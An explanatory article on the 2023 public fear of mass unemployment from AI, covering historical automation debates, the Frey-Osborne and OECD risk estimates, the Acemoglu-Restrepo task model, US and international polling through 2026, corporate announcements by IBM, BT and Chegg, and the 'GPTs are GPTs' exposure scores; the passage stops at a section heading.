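# Fears of mass unemployment from AI in 2023 and the debate on automation

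## Machines and jobs before ChatGPT

The fear that artificial intelligence (AI) would cause mass unemployment became widely debated in public in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text and computer code on request, in November 2022. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content, and much of its output resembled paid office work. Some people expected AI to end most paid work. Others expected new work to replace the old, as they thought it had after earlier inventions. Still others thought the result depended on how companies and governments designed and controlled the technology. Economists had by then argued about machines and jobs for two centuries, and much of the vocabulary of the 2023 debate comes from those arguments.

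### Terms

Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one, so they leave out people who have given up looking. Economists therefore also watch the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Workers who lose their jobs to machines may stop looking for work, which lowers that rate, or take worse-paid jobs, and in either case they are not counted as unemployed.

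Technological unemployment occurs when machines take over work faster than new work appears. A technology can eliminate a million jobs without causing it if a million others open at about the same time and the same people can do them.

Automation is the use of a machine for a task that a person used to do, and displacement is the resulting loss of work. Augmentation is the use of a machine to make workers more productive while they keep their jobs. The difference between automation and augmentation is easy to see for one worker but harder to see for a whole trade. Suppose a translation agency buys software that produces first drafts. The translators who correct the drafts work faster and keep their jobs, so the software augments their work. But if customers do not order more translations, the agency will soon need fewer translators, and the same software will have displaced those it lets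 go.

### Alarms from 1589 to 1966

When the English inventor William Lee built a knitting machine in 1589 and asked Queen Elizabeth I for a patent, she refused, saying that the machine would make beggars of her subjects. By the late 18th century, the British state was protecting machines instead. Frey and Osborne (2013) recount in *The Future of Employment* that Parliament made destroying machinery punishable by death in 1769 and later revoked a 1551 law banning gig mills, machines for finishing woollen cloth. Between 1811 and 1816, the Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their trades, rioted and broke machines, and the government sent 12,000 men against them.

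The rioters had some reason to fear for their skills, because nineteenth-century factories mostly replaced trained craftsmen with machines and less trained workers. Frey and Osborne give the example of plough making. In one workshop, two men made a plough in 11 operations, which took 118 hours of labour. A factory with 52 workers split the job into 97 tasks, used steam power for 72 of them and needed 3.75 hours of labour per plough.

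Historians still disagree about what happened to pay. The most optimistic estimate that Frey and Osborne collect, by Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, is that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein estimated that working-class living standards improved by less than 15 per cent between 1770 and 1870. Robert Allen found that real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew, and rose in line with productivity only afterwards. Historians agree that living standards eventually improved, but if Allen is right, a cloth finisher who was thirty in 1811 was close to seventy before wages began to keep up with productivity.

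David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time, came to share the Luddites' concern about machines. He announced his change of mind in a chapter added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He had previously believed that labour-saving machines benefited everyone, apart from some inconvenience while workers changed trades. He had reasoned that if a machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings, and customers wanted only twice as many, some stocking makers would lose their jobs. But the money that had paid them would still exist, and its owner would want to earn a profit on it. Because people's desire for goods other than food has no clear limit, the owner would hire them to make something else.

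His new chapter gives an example in which this fails. An employer has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and equipment and £13,000 set aside for wages. In a normal year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 of profit. One year he has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half make goods worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, he has £5,500 left for wages instead of £13,000. The smaller workforce then uses the machine to produce £7,500 of goods a year, enough to replace the £5,500 and pay him £2,000 again. His profit is unchanged, so he has no reason to mind that output has halved and wages have fallen by more than half. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

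He qualified this argument heavily. His example assumes a sudden invention, but in practice machines are introduced gradually and bought mostly with new savings, not with money that already pays wages. Cheaper goods also let owners save more, and those savings later pay for more workers. A country that discouraged machinery would also drive capital abroad, and that capital would no longer employ anyone at home. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say objected to the example itself, arguing that no one would install a machine in order to produce less. By the 1870s the question had faded in Britain, as workers' incomes rose too.

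The term "technological unemployment" became popular during the next great wave of joblessness. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that readers would hear a great deal about it. He defined it as unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Skidelsky (2012) points out in *Labour's Paradise Lost* that Keynes distinguished this from the unemployment caused by slumps, for which he proposed remedies a few years later. The two are hard to separate in practice because both appear in the figures as people without jobs.

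Keynes made two forecasts in the essay. For the near future, he called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". For 2030, he expected living standards in the advanced countries to be four to eight times as high as in 1930, with so little need for labour that people might share the remaining work by each working fifteen hours a week. In the second forecast, people work less because they have enough, not because they can't find jobs. A full-time week in rich countries is still more than twice that long, and the economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, judged the prediction that technology would remove the need for work to be far off the mark.

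The next alarm was over computers, in the United States. On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum announcing, among other upheavals, "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, three men prepared the text, among them the economist Robert Theobald, and its signers included the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin. They predicted that machines would do so much of the work that human labour would earn less and less, and that wages could no longer be the way to distribute income. They asked that everyone be guaranteed "an adequate income as a matter of right", in a passage reproduced in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*. In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, Theobald (1964) rejected the comparison with the previous 150 years of industrial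 change because, he argued, machines could now almost repair themselves and run with a few people at the controls.

In August 1964, Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the economist Robert Solow. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books later described its purpose as to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that the economy was already booming when the commission began work. US unemployment fell from about 5.0 per cent that August to 3.8 per cent when the commission reported in February 1966, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), accepted that new machines put particular workers out of work and recommended public help for them, but did not find that technology was causing lasting unemployment.

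The prediction of a crisis soon proved wrong. It is less clear what the low unemployment of 1966 shows about automation, because the boom and spending on the Vietnam War would have lowered the rate anyway. But the episode does show that well-informed people can see a new kind of machine, conclude that this time is different, and be wrong about the following years.

### Forty-seven per cent or nine

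Earlier warnings included no estimate of how many jobs a technology could affect. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation by computer.

Frey and Osborne first identified three kinds of tasks that engineers could not yet automate: perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative tasks, and tasks that need social skills, such as negotiating or caring for people. They and a group of machine-learning researchers then read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They rated only occupations they felt confident about.

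To extend these judgements to all 702 occupations in their data, they took nine O\*NET ratings that correspond to the three obstacles, among them finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns a flexible relation between ratings and labels, on the 70 labelled cases. For each occupation the classifier works out a value *f* from the nine ratings and turns it into a probability:

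P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of zero gives a probability of one half, and an *f* of about 0.85 gives 0.7. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk and those below 0.3 as low risk. By their count, the high-risk group accounted for 47 per cent of employment in 2010, the middle group for 19 per cent and the low-risk group for 33 per cent.

To test the method, they repeatedly trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. That is a good result, but it only shows that the experts' labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine ratings. If the experts misjudged what computers would be able to do, the classifier learned the same misjudgement.

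Frey and Osborne put most workers in transport, office administration and factory production in the high-risk group, along with cashiers and telemarketers. They rated paralegals as high risk and lawyers as low risk. Risk fell as pay and education rose, and they thought it unlikely that highly creative occupations would be automated in the next decades. The exposure studies of 2023 contradicted much of this ordering.

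The 47 per cent figure was a looser forecast than its fame suggests. Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs could be automated over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", which meant sometime between 2023 and 2033. They said they had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. Their calculation left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs. Other researchers nevertheless applied the scores to their own countries and estimated that about 35 per cent of jobs in Finland and 59 per cent in Germany could be automated.

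Writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected to estimating the risk of automation for whole occupations. They pointed out in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that machines usually replace tasks, that most occupations contain many tasks, and that people with the same job title often spend their days differently. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 per cent chance of automation, yet only 24 per cent of those clerks could do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, which computers handled badly. Retail salespeople scored 92 per cent, but only 4 per cent of them worked with neither.

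To use this variation, Arntz and colleagues turned to PIAAC, an international survey in which workers report what they do at work. The survey's occupation codes are coarse, so each American respondent matched several of the 2013 scores. To give each worker a personal score, they first estimated how the scores varied with people's tasks and with other factors such as education, income and firm size. They used the estimate to predict a score for each person, gave more weight to whichever of that person's possible scores lay closest to the prediction, and estimated again until the weights stopped changing. With the same 70 per cent cut-off as before, 9 per cent of US workers were at high risk. The average for 21 countries was also 9 per cent, with Korea at 6 and Austria at 12.

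The 47 and 9 per cent estimates rest on the same 70 expert labels, so the gap between them does not reflect a disagreement about what computers can do. Both count the jobs above a cut-off, so the lower figure does not mean that four-fifths of the threatened work turned out to be safe. Most jobs scored near the extremes in 2013, but many moved towards the middle in the 2016 scores. A bookkeeper whose score drops from 98 to 65 per cent no longer counts as high-risk, although machines could still take over much of the job. Some of that movement is probably a statistical effect, since predictions from this kind of model vary less than the scores that go into it. The task-based method is more realistic, but I would not trust its 9 per cent figure much more than the 47 per cent.

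Arntz and colleagues do not treat their own figure as a forecast of job losses either. Firms adopt machines slowly. In one survey, only 4 per cent of German firms had started, or were about to start, projects under a national programme for digital industry. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can move to other tasks in the same job. Lower costs can also bring in more customers. They cite research by Gregory and others, which found that computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010 because the extra demand outweighed the labour saved.

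### The task model

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Their framework accounts for both the loss of tasks and the gains from other sources.

Automation moves tasks from people to machines. Employers then need fewer workers to produce the same output, and a smaller share of income goes to wages. This displacement effect lowers the demand for labour.

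But employers automate because the machine is cheaper. As costs fall, prices can fall, and customers buy more of the product or have money left over for something else. Production grows, and so does demand for workers in tasks that machines don't do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect. Its size depends on how much the machine saves. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker displaces as many people as a much cheaper one but increases production much less.

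The third effect comes from new tasks for people, such as monitoring the machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect because new tasks give people a larger part in production again. In their model, it always raises the demand for labour.

The accounting fits in a line. Let *Y* be the value of output, *s* the share of it that workers receive, *w* the average wage and *L* the number of workers. Total pay equals *wL*, and it also equals *sY*, so

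L = sY / w

For small changes, in percentages, this becomes

change in L ≈ productivity effect − displacement + reinstatement − change in w

where the productivity effect is the growth of *Y*, and displacement and reinstatement are the fall and the rise in *s*. This is a simplification. The full version also separates out shifts between industries, some of which use much more labour than others, and changes in the balance of labour and machinery that come from their prices alone.

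The table works through two cases with invented numbers, for a small economy in which every worker earns £50,000.

| Invented example | Output (Y) | Workers' share (s) | Total pay (sY) | Workers (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | £100 million | 60% | £60 million | 1,200 |
| Automation alone | £110 million | 50% | £55 million | 1,100 |
| Automation with new tasks | £112.5 million | 56% | £63 million | 1,260 |

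With automation but no new tasks, output rises 10 per cent and 100 people lose their jobs. Output would have had to reach £120 million for the productivity effect alone to keep all 1,200 in work. When new tasks accompany the same automation, they restore most of the share that workers lost and add a little to output. Employment ends 60 higher than it began, even though the workers' share is still lower than it was.

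The result in this example depends heavily on the fixed wage. If pay could fall to about £45,800, the £55 million in the first case would still employ all 1,200 people, each earning about a twelfth less. Weaker demand for labour can therefore reduce pay, jobs or both, so we cannot conclude from a low unemployment rate alone that automation has done workers no harm.

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the framework to industry data and attributed the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. They inferred these effects because nobody records when tasks move to machines or new tasks appear. Their estimate of displacement could therefore include other factors that lower workers' share of income, if the method fails to remove them. Still, their result counts against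 the view that reinstatement reliably keeps pace with displacement.

### The lump of labour

Economists typically respond to people who fear that machines will take jobs by accusing them of the "lump of labour" fallacy. This is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. If that were true, a machine that did a tenth of the work would permanently leave a tenth of workers without jobs.

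The belief is false because cheaper production leads people to buy more, and new tasks appear. Anyone who calculates future unemployment directly from a list of tasks that a machine can do makes this mistake, and some popular uses of the 47 per cent figure came close to it.

But people often read too much into the reply. It shows that the amount of work can grow, but not whether people will do the added work or what it will pay. In the invented case of automation alone, output grows by a tenth and employment still falls, because machines do more of the production. Ricardo still believed that human wants have no clear limit when he changed his mind about machinery, so nobody can dismiss his 1821 chapter as an instance of the fallacy.

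The same chapter makes the point with horses instead of machines. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would get a larger harvest if he fed horses with the food that supports fifty of the men, so he makes the switch. Society needs at least as much grain as before, and the farm produces more of it, but unless the farmer's income rises enough to employ the men as well as the horses, some of them lose their work. Ricardo accepted that they might find work in manufacturing or as servants if the land produced enough more. Whether they do depends on how much production grows, whether employers elsewhere need people or more horses for the extra work, and whether the wage offered is enough to live on.

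## What people feared in 2023

Many Americans began to worry about AI in 2023, when jobs were unusually easy to find. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment at 3.4 per cent in January and again in April, the lowest rate since 1969, and it stayed below 4 per cent for the rest of the year. Few people can have been worried because they had already lost a job to AI. People had tried ChatGPT or read about it, and had seen forecasts such as Goldman Sachs's March estimate that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation.

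The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan US polling organisation, regularly asks adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. It has stayed within two points of that level since. But people can be concerned about AI for many reasons, so the polls that asked about work are more useful here.

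### Other people's jobs and one's own

*AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Pew survey of 11,004 US adults conducted between 12 and 18 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sixty-two per cent expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 28 per cent expected a major impact on themselves. A major impact does not necessarily mean losing a job. When Pew asked how AI at work would affect them personally, 16 per cent expected more help than harm, 15 per cent expected more harm than help, 30 per cent expected equal amounts and 38 per cent were not sure.

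In a survey with Bentley University between 8 and 15 May 2023, the polling company Gallup asked 5,458 US adults how AI would affect the total number of US jobs over the next ten years. *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*, by Marken and Nicola, reports that 75 per cent expected fewer jobs, 19 per cent expected no effect and 6 per cent expected more. On this question the public was much closer to the signers of the 1964 memorandum than to the economists who answered them.

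People worried much less about their own jobs. In telephone interviews between 1 and 23 August 2023, Gallup (2023) asked 491 employed adults whether they were worried about each of six things happening to them "in the near future". Twenty-two per cent worried that technology would make their job obsolete, up from 15 per cent in 2021. The figure had been 17 per cent in 2019, 15 per cent in 2018 and 13 per cent in 2017, when the wording was slightly different. The margin of error is five points either way, but Gallup judged the rise since 2021 statistically significant. None of the other five worries had grown significantly, though more workers feared a cut in their benefits (31 per cent) or wages (24 per cent) than feared obsolescence.

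Much of the gap between 75 and 22 per cent can be explained without assuming that people contradicted themselves. If everyone expected AI to eliminate one job in ten, they would all tell a pollster that they expected fewer jobs, and nine in ten could still be right to feel safe. The two questions also cover different periods, and someone who expects trouble in eight years has no reason to worry about "the near future".

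Those explanations work less well for the Pew survey, because the same people answered both questions about the same 20 years. Some of them had retired or were close to it, so AI at work was unlikely to affect them. Others may have known their own job better than anyone else's. They would remember its awkward customers and undocumented procedures, but imagine only a job title when asked about "workers generally". Arntz and colleagues had made a similar point about tasks in 2016. People may also have been too optimistic about themselves, as they tend to be about illness and divorce, and the polls alone are not enough to distinguish that from good judgement.

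Workers have failed to foresee layoffs before. Gallup has asked about them since 1997, and in August 2008, a month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, only 15 per cent of workers worried about being laid off. A year later, just after the recession had ended, 31 per cent did. People's worries in 2023, which were low about their own jobs and high about jobs in general, are therefore weak evidence of how safe jobs were.

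People outside the United States shared the fear. Between 26 May and 9 June 2023, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 22,816 adults in 31 countries. Among those with jobs, 57 per cent thought AI was likely to change how they did their job within five years, while here too a much smaller share, 36 per cent, thought it was likely to replace the job.

### Who worried most

Older people were more pessimistic about jobs in the country as a whole, while younger workers were more worried about losing their own. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, Marken and Nicola found that 80 per cent of adults aged 60 and over expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, against about two-thirds of those under 30. In Gallup's August poll, 28 per cent of workers aged 18 to 34 feared that technology would make their own job obsolete, compared with 14 per cent of those aged 55 and over. A 60-year-old worker who expects there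 to be fewer jobs in ten years may have retired by then.

For as long as Gallup had asked workers whether they feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, those without degrees had worried more, which made sense when automation mostly meant factory robots and self-service tills. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that the share of graduates who were worried rose from 8 to 20 per cent between 2021 and 2023, while the share among other workers stayed at about 24 per cent. Lydia Saad, Gallup's director of US social research, told Marketplace (2023) that the increase had happened "almost exclusively" among graduates. ChatGPT is a plausible cause because it could write prose and computer code, but the two polls were two years apart and Gallup asked about technology in general.

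Graduates had become as worried as other workers, but not more so. The most worried groups in August 2023 were still workers with household incomes below $50,000 (36 per cent) and those with no education beyond high school (32 per cent). Each of those groups had only about 80 people, so the exact figures could be quite inaccurate. But in the Bentley-Gallup survey, which was more than ten times as large, adults without a bachelor's degree were also more likely to expect fewer jobs nationally (80 per cent, compared with 68 per cent of those with one).

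This differs from, but doesn't reverse, the ranking Frey and Osborne published ten years earlier, in which risk fell steadily with education. Graduates were newly worried in 2023, while poorer workers had been worried all along, possibly because losing any job harms them more.

### How the wording changes the answer

The figures available in 2023 on AI and jobs ranged from frightening to reassuring. Pollsters asked workers about the future of their own jobs in several ways.

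In June 2023 the pollster Harris surveyed 2,037 US adults, 1,225 of whom had jobs, for the American Staffing Association (ASA), a trade body for temporary staffing agencies. According to the ASA's *AI Outlook* (2023), 47 per cent of the workers agreed that "Automation could easily replace my job". In August, 22 per cent of workers told Gallup they were worried about their jobs becoming obsolete. In a separate series of Gallup surveys between 2023 and early 2026, only 3 to 4 per cent of workers in most rounds thought new technology was very likely to eliminate their job within five years.

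| Survey | What the workers said about their own job | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ASA, June 2023 | Automation could easily replace it | 47% |
| Ipsos, 31 countries, May–June 2023 | AI is likely to replace it within five years | 36% |
| Gallup, August 2023 | They worry that technology will make it obsolete in the near future | 22% |
| Gallup, 2023 to early 2026 | New technology is very likely to eliminate it within five years | 3–4% in most rounds |

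These answers are compatible, because a worker can believe that a machine could do the job, doubt that the employer will buy one soon, and not worry about it. Only 26 per cent of the workers in the ASA survey expected automation to hurt their careers, and 27 per cent expected it to help. The 47 per cent figure measures something close to workers' perception of what economists call exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The bottom row is closer to a forecast of displacement.

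Another weakness of agree-or-disagree statements is that many people tend to agree with whatever the interviewer puts to them. In the ASA survey, 74 per cent agreed that automation would raise unemployment by taking jobs away, and 48 per cent agreed that it would not fundamentally change the number of jobs. If the same adults answered both, at least 22 per cent agreed with both statements, although the two are very hard to reconcile. ASA also reported that the share of workers who thought automation could easily replace them had risen 20 points from 27 per cent in 2017, but the 2017 statement gave "robots, AI" as examples and the 2023 one did not. The rise probably reflects a real change, though perhaps not one of exactly that size.

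Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent US surveys of attitudes to AI and found that many people take a middle answer when there is one. In Pew's 2026 survey, 37 per cent said they were equally concerned and excited, which reduced the positive group to 9 per cent. In all five surveys, more people still had a negative view than a positive one.

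Pollsters can also load a question by putting two claims into one answer. In June 2026 Ipsos (2026) asked 1,533 people to choose between two statements about AI in the workplace. Sixty-seven per cent chose the statement that AI makes workers' experience worse "by eliminating jobs" and by putting more pressure on them to be productive. Thirty per cent chose a statement about freeing up time from repetitive tasks. Someone who expected more pressure but no job losses would have had to choose the first statement, so the 67 per cent does not measure how many people expect AI to eliminate jobs.

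### IBM, BT and Chegg

Company announcements linked the fear to specific names and numbers. Three of the best-known came within three weeks in May 2023, two of them just before the Bentley-Gallup survey began.

On 1 May, Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of the technology company IBM, told Bloomberg that IBM would pause or slow hiring for back-office jobs that AI could do, such as those in human resources. About 26,000 IBM employees did not work directly with customers, and Krishna said he could easily see AI and automation replacing 30 per cent of them, or about 7,800, over five years. This was a forecast, and part of the reduction would come from not replacing people who left, but many headlines reported it as a plan to replace 7,800 people. IBM said afterwards that it had no blanket hiring pause.

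Two years later, Krishna told The Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff. IBM's total employment had risen because the company had hired more programmers and salespeople. In early 2026, IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. The five-year forecast period is not over, but by 2025 IBM had reported replacing only a small fraction of the jobs it had forecast. A hiring pause like IBM's is hard to find in unemployment figures because nobody loses a job, and the person who would have been hired looks elsewhere.

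BT, the British telecoms company, announced larger and firmer cuts on 18 May. It planned to cut up to 55,000 jobs by the end of the decade, reducing its workforce, including contractors, from 130,000 to between 75,000 and 90,000. News reports often led with AI, but Philip Jansen, then the chief executive, attributed only about 10,000 of the cuts to AI and other automation. Most of the rest would follow from completing BT's fibre network, which needed thousands of engineers to build and far fewer to maintain. By March 2025 the workforce had fallen to about 116,000. Allison Kirkby, Jansen's successor, told the Financial Times in June 2025 that the original plan did not reflect the full potential of AI and that BT might be even smaller by the end of the decade.

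Chegg, an American company that sells homework help to students, suffered the most sudden damage. On 1 May its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that students' interest in ChatGPT had jumped since March and was slowing growth in new customers. The share price fell by almost half the next day, although Chegg had announced its own study assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, two weeks earlier. The company then cut staff repeatedly, and in October 2025 it announced that it would lay off 388 people, about 45 per cent of those who remained. It blamed AI and a fall in traffic from Google.

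Chegg's investors were right to be alarmed, and AI did more harm to jobs there than at the other two companies. Those jobs were lost because Chegg's customers found a cheaper substitute, not because Chegg automated its employees' tasks. A survey of what employers plan to automate would miss such losses, because employers don't plan them.

In a Gallup survey that The Columbian reported in September 2023, 16 per cent of human resources leaders at Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, expected AI to replace jobs at their company within a year, and 72 per cent expected it within three years. By that September, AI had also become a central issue in the Hollywood strikes.

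### The same questions in 2026

Reuters and Ipsos have polled Americans about AI repeatedly since 2023 but have changed many of the questions. Their May 2023 poll covered 4,415 adults, according to The Hill (2023). Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reported that more than two-thirds were concerned about AI's negative effects and 61 per cent believed it could threaten civilisation. In June 2026, 73 per cent of 4,531 adults said they were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68 per cent in 2023, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The rise is small but probably real, since each poll has a margin of error of about two points.

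Those two figures concern AI in general. The Reuters/Ipsos figures on jobs have no counterpart from 2023. In August 2025, 71 per cent were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). In June 2026, 53 per cent feared that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job. The record in the headline of Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) was the 39 per cent who thought AI was having a negative impact on society, a question first asked in March 2026.

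Gallup and Pew have kept some questions the same for longer, so their figures give a better idea of what changed.

| Question to US adults or workers | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years (Bentley-Gallup) | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| Worried that technology will make their own job obsolete (Gallup, workers) | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% | 50% | 52% |
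| Worried about increased use of AI (Reuters/Ipsos) | 68% | – | 73% |

The first row comes from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The 27 per cent in the second comes from Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), and dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026) calls it a new high. Fear eased slightly by 2025 and then rose past its 2023 level on both job questions. The national figure moved surprisingly little given how enormously AI improved. One reason may be that three-quarters of Americans already expected fewer jobs in 2023, which left little room for an increase. The question also doesn't measure how many jobs people expect to be lost. Someone who in 2023 expected AI to eliminate 2 per cent of jobs, and now expects it to eliminate 40 per cent, gives the same answer both times.

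Young adults changed their minds the most. In 2023 they were the age group least likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the Bentley-Gallup surveys, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who expected fewer jobs rose from 62 per cent in 2025 to 75 per cent in 2026. Pew asks a similar question about the next 20 years, but McClain and Park can track the answers only from 2024. Between then and June 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent among adults under 30 and from 64 to 71 per cent among all adults. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs and that Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic.

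Few of these people seem to think that AI will fail as a technology. In October 2026 the research company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 US adults for the news site Axios. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs. This expectation is closer to Ricardo's example of the farmer and the horses than to the lump-of-labour fallacy.

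## What the 2023 forecasts measured

Most of the figures quoted in 2023 about AI taking jobs were estimates of exposure, not predictions of job losses. Of the six best-known studies, only the World Economic Forum's predicted fewer jobs overall, although more of the employers it surveyed expected AI to add jobs than to cut them. The headline figures ranged from about 2 per cent of jobs to about 70 per cent of working time, mostly because the researchers counted different things, not because they disagreed about what AI could do.

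### Three scores for the same job

In March 2023, within days of the release of GPT-4, four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, published *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The paper rated how much large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up American work. It counted a task as exposed if AI could at least halve the time a person needs for it without making the result worse, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

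The raters imagined a worker of average skill with a laptop and gave each task one of three labels:

- E0, no exposure: AI would not halve the time, or the quality would suffer.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot such as ChatGPT could halve the time on its own.
- E2, exposure through software: a chatbot could not do it alone, but software that someone might build on top of it could.

The ratings covered 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader activities from O\*NET, the occupational database that Frey and Osborne had also used. The researchers labelled the obviously physical activities. Contractors experienced in checking OpenAI's models labelled most of the others, and GPT-4 separately labelled every task.

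Eloundou and colleagues then calculated three scores for each occupation. With E1 and E2 standing for the shares of tasks that have each label, the scores are

lower = E1

middle = E1 + 0.5 · E2

upper = E1 + E2

The middle score counts E2 tasks at half weight because someone would first have to pay for the software. The table applies the labels to an invented job, a letting agency assistant. Some of the reasons come from the raters' instructions, which described a model that could process at most 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year.

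| Task (invented job) | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write advertisements for flats | E1 | A chatbot can draft them |
| Answer tenants' routine emails | E1 | A chatbot can draft them |
| Translate notices for tenants | E1 | A chatbot can translate |
| Summarise thirty-page leases | E2 | Too long for the chatbot alone |
| Compare this month's local rents | E2 | Needs current facts from the internet |
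| Find a flat's past repairs in the files | E2 | Needs access to the agency's records |
| Copy details from scanned references | E2 | Needs software that reads images |
| Show flats to visitors | E0 | Happens in person |
| Check flats for damp | E0 | Happens in person |
| Test smoke alarms | E0 | Physical |

Three tasks are E1 and four are E2, so the lower score is 30 per cent, the middle score is 30 + 20 = 50 per cent and the upper score is 70 per cent. On the middle score, the job just qualifies as having at least half of its tasks exposed. If a rater decided that software would not halve the time spent searching the files, the middle score would fall to 45 per cent and the job would no longer qualify.

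These percentages don't measure how much working time AI would save. If each task takes four hours of a 40-hour week and AI halves the time for the seven exposed tasks, the assistant saves 14 hours, or 35 per cent of the week. An agency with three such assistants would gain 42 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. The exposure score would be 70 per cent whether the agency dismissed one of the three, took on more flats, or gave everyone a shorter week.

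Newspapers quoted the results for the middle score, which put about 80 per cent of US workers in occupations with at least 10 per cent of their tasks exposed and about 19 per cent in occupations with at least half exposed. In the human ratings, 3 per cent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed on the lower score, and up to 49 per cent had half or more exposed on the upper score. These figures differ because the lower score covers only what people could do with a chatbot in early 2023, while the upper score also includes all the software that the raters found easy to imagine.

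The raters had been told to be generous in imagining what AI could do. The sample answers in their instructions rated negotiating contracts E2, because each side could describe its position to a language model and ask it to settle the dispute. Prescribing medicine for allergies was also rated E2, although a doctor would still have to make the final decision. An upper score therefore includes tasks that customers, regulators or colleagues might never let AI do.

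The raters also agreed less than the published figures suggest. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed 81 per cent of the time on whether a task was E1, but each gave that label to only about 15 per cent of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75 per cent of the time. Their ratings of whole occupations were more alike, at least on the middle score, but on the upper score GPT-4 rated 86 occupations as fully exposed and the human raters only 15.

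Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged most of these weaknesses. They called the 50 per cent threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and said their raters knew AI well but did not know most of the jobs. They also warned that their results would be largely invalid if jobs can't be divided into separate tasks. Barbers came out as fairly exposed, an odd result that the researchers attributed to not weighting tasks by importance. They did not predict when firms would adopt AI or try to separate tasks in which AI would help workers from tasks in which it would displace them.

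The ranking of occupations is probably the finding that holds up best. Better-paid work was generally more exposed. Among jobs that take two to four years of preparation, such as graphic design, about 35 per cent of workers were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed on the middle score, compared with none among jobs that take three months or less, such as dishwashing. The raters found no tasks that AI could speed up in 34 occupations, including stonemasons, short-order cooks and athletes. This ranking is nearly the reverse of Frey and Osborne's, which helps to explain why graduates had started to worry.

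### Three hundred million full-time equivalents

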